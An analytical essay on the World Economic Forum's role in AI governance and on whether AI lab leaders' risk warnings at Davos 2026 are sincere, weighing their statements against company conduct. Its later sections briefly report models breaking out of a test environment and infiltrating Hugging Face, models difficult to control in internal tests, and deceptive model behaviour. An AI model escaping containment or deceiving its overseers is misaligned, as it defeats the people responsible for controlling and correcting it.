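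The Forum can also point to how much it has opened up. The World Economic Forum's *In charts* (2025) describes early meetings of a few hundred people, mostly from the private sector, who came from a few dozen mainly European countries. The AI Global Alliance now includes more than 600 organisations. Anyone can watch over 200 sessions of the annual meeting online, and a series of public panels in Davos is in its 23rd year. A growing number of Southern governments also choose to attend.

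The companies' knowledge and reach are good reasons to consult them, but not to let them pay for the venue and help choose the topics. A list of 600 member organisations doesn't show whose views prevail. In the working group on the Forum's 2024 advice to governments, 14% of the members came from civil society, and almost everyone who drafted the text worked for a single consultancy.

Streaming makes the meeting more transparent, and the World Economic Forum reports that views of live sessions doubled in 2026. Viewers can hear what a minister says on stage but can't propose a subject, and the small discussions that Allgood described depend on few people being present.

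Southern governments choose to attend, and this is the hardest point for critics to answer because it shows that those governments get something from Davos. That may be investment, though, and a president who comes to meet investors has not endorsed the Forum as a place to settle AI policy. Governments can stay away, but this has little effect. Nair points out that Brazil's president and finance minister were both absent in 2026, and the meeting went ahead with record numbers of political leaders.

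Larry Fink, the Forum's interim co-chair, conceded much of the criticism when he opened that meeting. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Welcoming Remarks and Special Address* (2026), he said many people found the gathering out of step with the moment, that there was "some truth to the critique", and that the world now placed "far less trust in us to help shape what comes next". He called Davos "an elite gathering trying to shape a world that belongs to everyone" and acknowledged that many of the people most affected by its discussions would never attend. He also warned that the early gains from AI were going to the owners of models, data and infrastructure.

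Fink still defended the participants, saying they had not come to congratulate themselves. Semafor (2026) reported that he was harsher when he spoke to the news outlet on the conference's opening evening, describing the Forum as cloistered and self-congratulatory. He proposed widening who gets a voice, being more transparent, and holding events in places such as Detroit, Dublin, Jakarta and Buenos Aires. Rogelberg (2026), in *BlackRock’s billionaire CEO warns AI could be capitalism’s next big failure*, noted that BlackRock had announced a retreat from many of its diversity goals a year earlier. Fink's admission matters because of who made it, but it concerns lost trust and is not evidence about who shapes AI policy. By September 2026, the Forum's annual report listed meetings held in Munich, Türkiye and the Chinese city of Dalian since the speech, but none in the four cities he had named.

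### Would another venue be fairer?

The Dalian meeting in June 2026 helps test whether the Davos location explains who attends. It drew more than 1,800 leaders from over 90 countries and regions, including the prime ministers of Guinea, Bangladesh and Mongolia. According to the World Economic Forum, about 1,000 of the participants were senior executives and 90 were government leaders. Business made up at least 55% of the meeting, close to its share at Davos. Holding the meeting in Asia changed the mix of countries far more than the mix of sectors.

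Governments can run such meetings themselves. The India AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was the fourth in a series that began in Britain in 2023 and the first in the Global South. An elected government hosted it and chose the themes, so Indian voters could in principle hold that government responsible for them. But the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all spoke there, and two of the three had been at Davos a month earlier. Any host that wants to influence how companies build AI has a reason to invite their leaders, who bring the same money and expertise whoever the host is.

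The United Nations offers a bigger change. All 193 member states had a right to take part in its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. This formally addresses the problem of the 118 countries, although a small delegation may not include an AI specialist. The General Assembly designed the Dialogue for exchanging views, and the Dialogue, like Davos, can't make binding rules. Companies and civil society can contribute too, so disputes over who speaks for whom will continue there.

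Those disputes have already reached another UN-convened body, the AI for Good Global Commission. Its co-chairs are Marc Benioff of Salesforce, who is a Forum trustee, and Paul Kagame of Rwanda. Kagame is from the Global South, but neither co-chair comes from civil society. The groups that signed the 2021 letter had warned of roughly this kind of arrangement, and it arose under the UN, the institution they wanted to protect.

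The UN does have one advantage over the Forum, which is that member states can vote to change a UN body's mandate or membership, or to close it down. They can't do that to a Forum programme. This gives governments a remedy, but it does much less for people whose governments ignore them. A resident of Querétaro who opposes a data centre would still need the Mexican government, or an accredited campaign group, to raise the matter in Geneva.

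## Are lab leaders' warnings at Davos sincere? Evidence from words and conduct

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, shared a stage at Davos for a session called "The Day After AGI". Both said that the technology they were building was dangerous and that they would prefer it to arrive more slowly, but neither offered to slow down. The World Economic Forum later published a transcript, so anyone can compare their statements with what their companies have done since.

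### What they said

Amodei had predicted in 2025 that a model would match Nobel laureates across many fields by 2026 or 2027. At Davos he said this would not be far off. He expected AI to speed up its own development, because models that write code and do research help to build the next generation. He thought models might do most or all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months. Hassabis kept to his estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. He thought coding and mathematics were easier to automate because answers can be checked quickly, while a chemist may have to run an experiment to check one. He also doubted that models could yet come up with a new theory or the right question to ask.

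Amodei's list of dangers included losing control of systems smarter than any human, bioterrorism, misuse by authoritarian governments and job losses. He called the situation a crisis that deserved almost all of society's effort. But both he and Hassabis rejected the view that disaster is the most likely outcome. Hassabis said researchers could solve the technical problems if they had enough time and worked together, and that racing would make this much harder.

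Hassabis suggested that a slightly slower pace might be good, if companies and countries could coordinate. Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's longer timeline and asked rhetorically why they couldn't slow down to match it. The moderator, Economist editor Zanny Minton Beddoes, replied, "Well, you could just slow down." Amodei said that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. He said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the race would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident the two of them could work that out.

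Others at Davos doubted that the technology was so close. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reported that Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" AGI. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who had left Meta two months earlier, went further, saying that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, would never reach human-level intelligence because they can't predict what happens in the physical world. LeCun has a commercial interest too, since his new company is developing the alternative he recommends. Events since then have favoured Amodei's forecast more than the sceptics expected. In November an unreleased Anthropic model proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years, although the proof does not test LeCun's claim about the physical world.

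Kahn's article overstates Amodei's forecast. Kahn wrote that Amodei expected half of white-collar jobs to disappear within five years, but in the transcript the forecast is for half of *entry-level* white-collar jobs, over one to five years.

On 26 January, days after the meeting, Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", a long essay on the risks he had previewed on stage. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026), he wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might lack the maturity to use it. He also argued that if democratic countries stopped developing AI, authoritarian ones would keep going. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes a passage in which he named AI companies themselves as a source of risk, because they control data centres and expertise and can influence millions of users.

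### Four explanations

Critics explain such warnings in four ways, and most of them were discussing the labs in general rather than Davos.

One explanation is that the warnings are advertising, since calling a product a threat to civilisation implies that it is powerful. Quartz called Amodei's essay a "positioning statement" that presented Anthropic as the only company voicing concern. A second explanation is that the labs want rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. LeCun accused Amodei, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman of this in 2023, and David Sacks, as the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of it in 2025. A third is that talk of future catastrophe distracts from present harms such as biased algorithms and pollution. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) makes this case and borrows the term "wishful worries" for imagined threats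 that overshadow current ones.

The fourth explanation is that the speakers believe what they say and race anyway. Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, made this accusation when he left the industry in September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026), he wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030 and that both companies were gambling with lives. At Davos, Minton Beddoes came closest to making the same point when she told Amodei that he could just slow down.

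These explanations can be true together, but they lead to different expectations about conduct.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Advertising | Dramatic warnings that cost the company little, especially when it needs customers or investors |
| Burdening smaller rivals | Support for laws that are costly for small firms, and opposition to laws aimed at the largest |
| Distraction from present harms | Much talk of future catastrophe and little of harm already under way |
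| Belief combined with racing | Real but limited sacrifices, and alarm inside the company that matches the public warnings |

### What the wording can show

Two studies have examined the language of AI executives. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) measured how closely their writing followed a doctrine of excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. He identified 19 powerful executives and investors, collected 32 of their essays, opinion pieces and book chapters, and chose 14 for close study, two each from the seven people who had written most on the subject. He labelled sentences that supported or contradicted the doctrine, gave some labels double weight, and adjusted for length. He then subtracted each text's "against" score from its "for" score to measure its adherence.

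Thirteen of the 14 texts acknowledged risks, and all 13 then justified, managed or resolved them in ways that favoured technology. The exception, a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, acknowledged none. But the executives differed widely. Amodei's 2023 remarks on safety opposed the doctrine more strongly than any other text, while five of the seven authors moved towards it over time.

The scoring cannot show whether a warning is sincere. Acknowledging a risk earns one point against the doctrine and proposing a technical solution earns two points for it, so an engineer who names a danger and suggests a good fix gets the same net score, one point in favour, as a salesman who does so to close a deal. The study also excluded most spoken remarks and found no eligible text by Hassabis, so it covers neither the Davos session nor one of its two speakers. Some of what they said there fits the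 pattern, such as Amodei's hope that looking inside models will reveal why they misbehave. Export controls, safety standards and a slower pace do not, because they are political remedies.

Belsunces Gonçalves makes a theoretical argument from selected statements and does not describe how he chose them. He argues that AGI attracts money through "deep hype", meaning promises set so far in the future that nobody can check them. He identifies nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain the hype, including what AGI is, when it will come and whether it might destroy humanity. The argument explains how hope and fear can both attract investors. But he counts both promises and warnings as hype, and treats both calls for regulation and opposition to it as ways for the technology elite to keep power, so it is hard to see what an executive could say that would count against the theory. He also presents AGI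 as technically infeasible, a premise that has become less plausible. And he places an open letter calling for a pause in AI training six days after Altman's Senate testimony in May 2023, although by his own dates it appeared almost two months before.

Neither method can identify a motive, because a frightened executive and a cynical one can write the same sentence. Pérez-Urbina warns that his scores don't measure anyone's beliefs, and says critics must check whether companies' lobbying, products and spending match their words.

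### What the companies did

The Davos session partly tests the distraction theory. Amodei and Hassabis talked at length about jobs, and both thought AI was beginning to affect junior workers. They did not discuss biased algorithms, copyright, or the water and power that data centres use. The theory is right about these omissions, but wrong if it means they avoided every present-day harm.

The companies' record on legislation offers little evidence that they want to burden small rivals. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a safety bill aimed at the most expensive models. OpenAI opposed it and argued for federal rules instead. Anthropic asked for changes that softened the bill, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed its successor, SB 53, whose heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.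 A company trying to crush start-ups would be unlikely to support a law that exempts them from its heaviest duties. Anthropic also gave $20 million in February 2026 to a campaign group that favours AI regulation, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had helped to fund a rival group that opposes most state AI laws. OpenAI's conduct looks more like ordinary resistance to regulation. The chip ban that Amodei advocated at Davos would burden rivals, but those rivals are Chinese companies, some of them large.

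By September 2026 Amodei had changed his answer to Minton Beddoes. OpenAI had disclosed that its models broke out of a test environment and infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had signed a petition asking the US government to help pace the automation of AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. He acknowledged that Anthropic's advocacy had drawn accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

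In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei about the dangers of a commercial race, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead gains if everybody slows down. Yet a sincere chief executive would also have called for a slowdown after that summer's events, so Amodei's change of mind doesn't show whether he was sincere. The sacrifices companies make are better evidence. On 28 September OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns, and Altman said the next day that the company sometimes chose not to train a model. Anthropic says it delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. These decisions gave up valuable time in the race, although both companies kept building more powerful systems.

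The White House accord of 29 September committed them to much less. Amodei, Brockman, Elon Musk, and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it alongside President Trump. Its formal name is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised internal controls, an independent auditor to check them, and a board committee to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

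Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies had already adopted or promised some of these measures. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, told the reporters that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race would reduce the risks. Signing required little of the companies, so it is weak evidence of what their leaders believe. The accord does say that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time, and Amodei said at the event that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". In November he followed his essay with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for AI legislation.

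The strongest evidence that the fear is real comes from inside the companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who knew of the internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models, which had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety, and several thought their bosses no longer understood how serious the risks were.

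Mills's sources are anonymous and she did not conduct a survey, so "many" could mean a large minority or a majority. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. If the warnings were only marketing, the people who test the models should be less worried than their employers sound in public, but Mills found that they were more worried.

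The evidence about Anthropic and OpenAI best fits the view that their leaders believe their warnings but race to build AI anyway. Advertising may still play a part, because caution can attract customers. Amodei has written that Anthropic wants companies to compete on safety, so a sincere warning from him may also be a good sales pitch. There is less evidence about Hassabis. Google signed the White House accord, but Mills's report doesn't cover his company. Altman did not attend Davos in 2026, so OpenAI's conduct is evidence about lab leaders generally, rather than about the warnings given there.

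### A self-interested warning can be true

Lab leaders' commercial interests are a reason to seek other views on AI risk, but not a reason to conclude that their warnings are wrong. Many other people have raised similar risks. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, left Google in 2023 to warn about them. Later that year, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged in the Bletchley Declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

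The warnings have continued from outside the American companies. China's premier, Li Qiang, raised the risks of AI at the Forum's meeting in Dalian in June 2026. He has political interests, but they do not include promoting Anthropic. A UN scientific panel co-chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa also raised the risks in July, the month of the UN's Global Dialogue. Bengio co-chairs the Forum's expert council on AGI, but he does not run a company that sells AI. Governments can therefore take the danger seriously without trusting Amodei, but they have reason to be careful when he and his competitors say who should manage it.

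### Questioned, or flattered?

Defenders of the Forum can say that Davos makes lab leaders answer questions in public. Minton Beddoes pressed them on whether they stood by their forecasts, why economists saw no clear effect on employment, whether independent labs like Anthropic could survive financially, and whether deceptive behaviour by models had made them more worried. Her remark about slowing down led to the most revealing exchange of the session, and because the Forum published it, readers can compare Amodei's January answer with his September essay.

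But she also compared the two men to the Beatles and the Rolling Stones, and the Forum's podcast host called them "rockstar AI founders" and two of the smartest human minds. She asked whether a public backlash might push governments into doing what "from your perspective might be stupid things", which invited the two executives to judge regulation by its effect on them. Nobody asked which AI laws their companies had supported or opposed, or what evidence would make them stop training a model.

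The audience had time for one question, and the co-founder of a company that builds data centres in space asked whether the apparent absence of aliens was an argument for pessimism about AI.

The choice of speakers mattered as much as the questions. When Altman testified to the US Senate in 2023, the psychologist Gary Marcus, on the same panel, told senators that AGI was not close. At Davos the two lab leaders disagreed about dates but shared most of their assumptions, and LeCun, who rejected those assumptions, made his case at another venue in town. Hassabis repeated that a slower pace would be better for the world. Minton Beddoes replied, "Well, you guys could do something about that," and closed the session.
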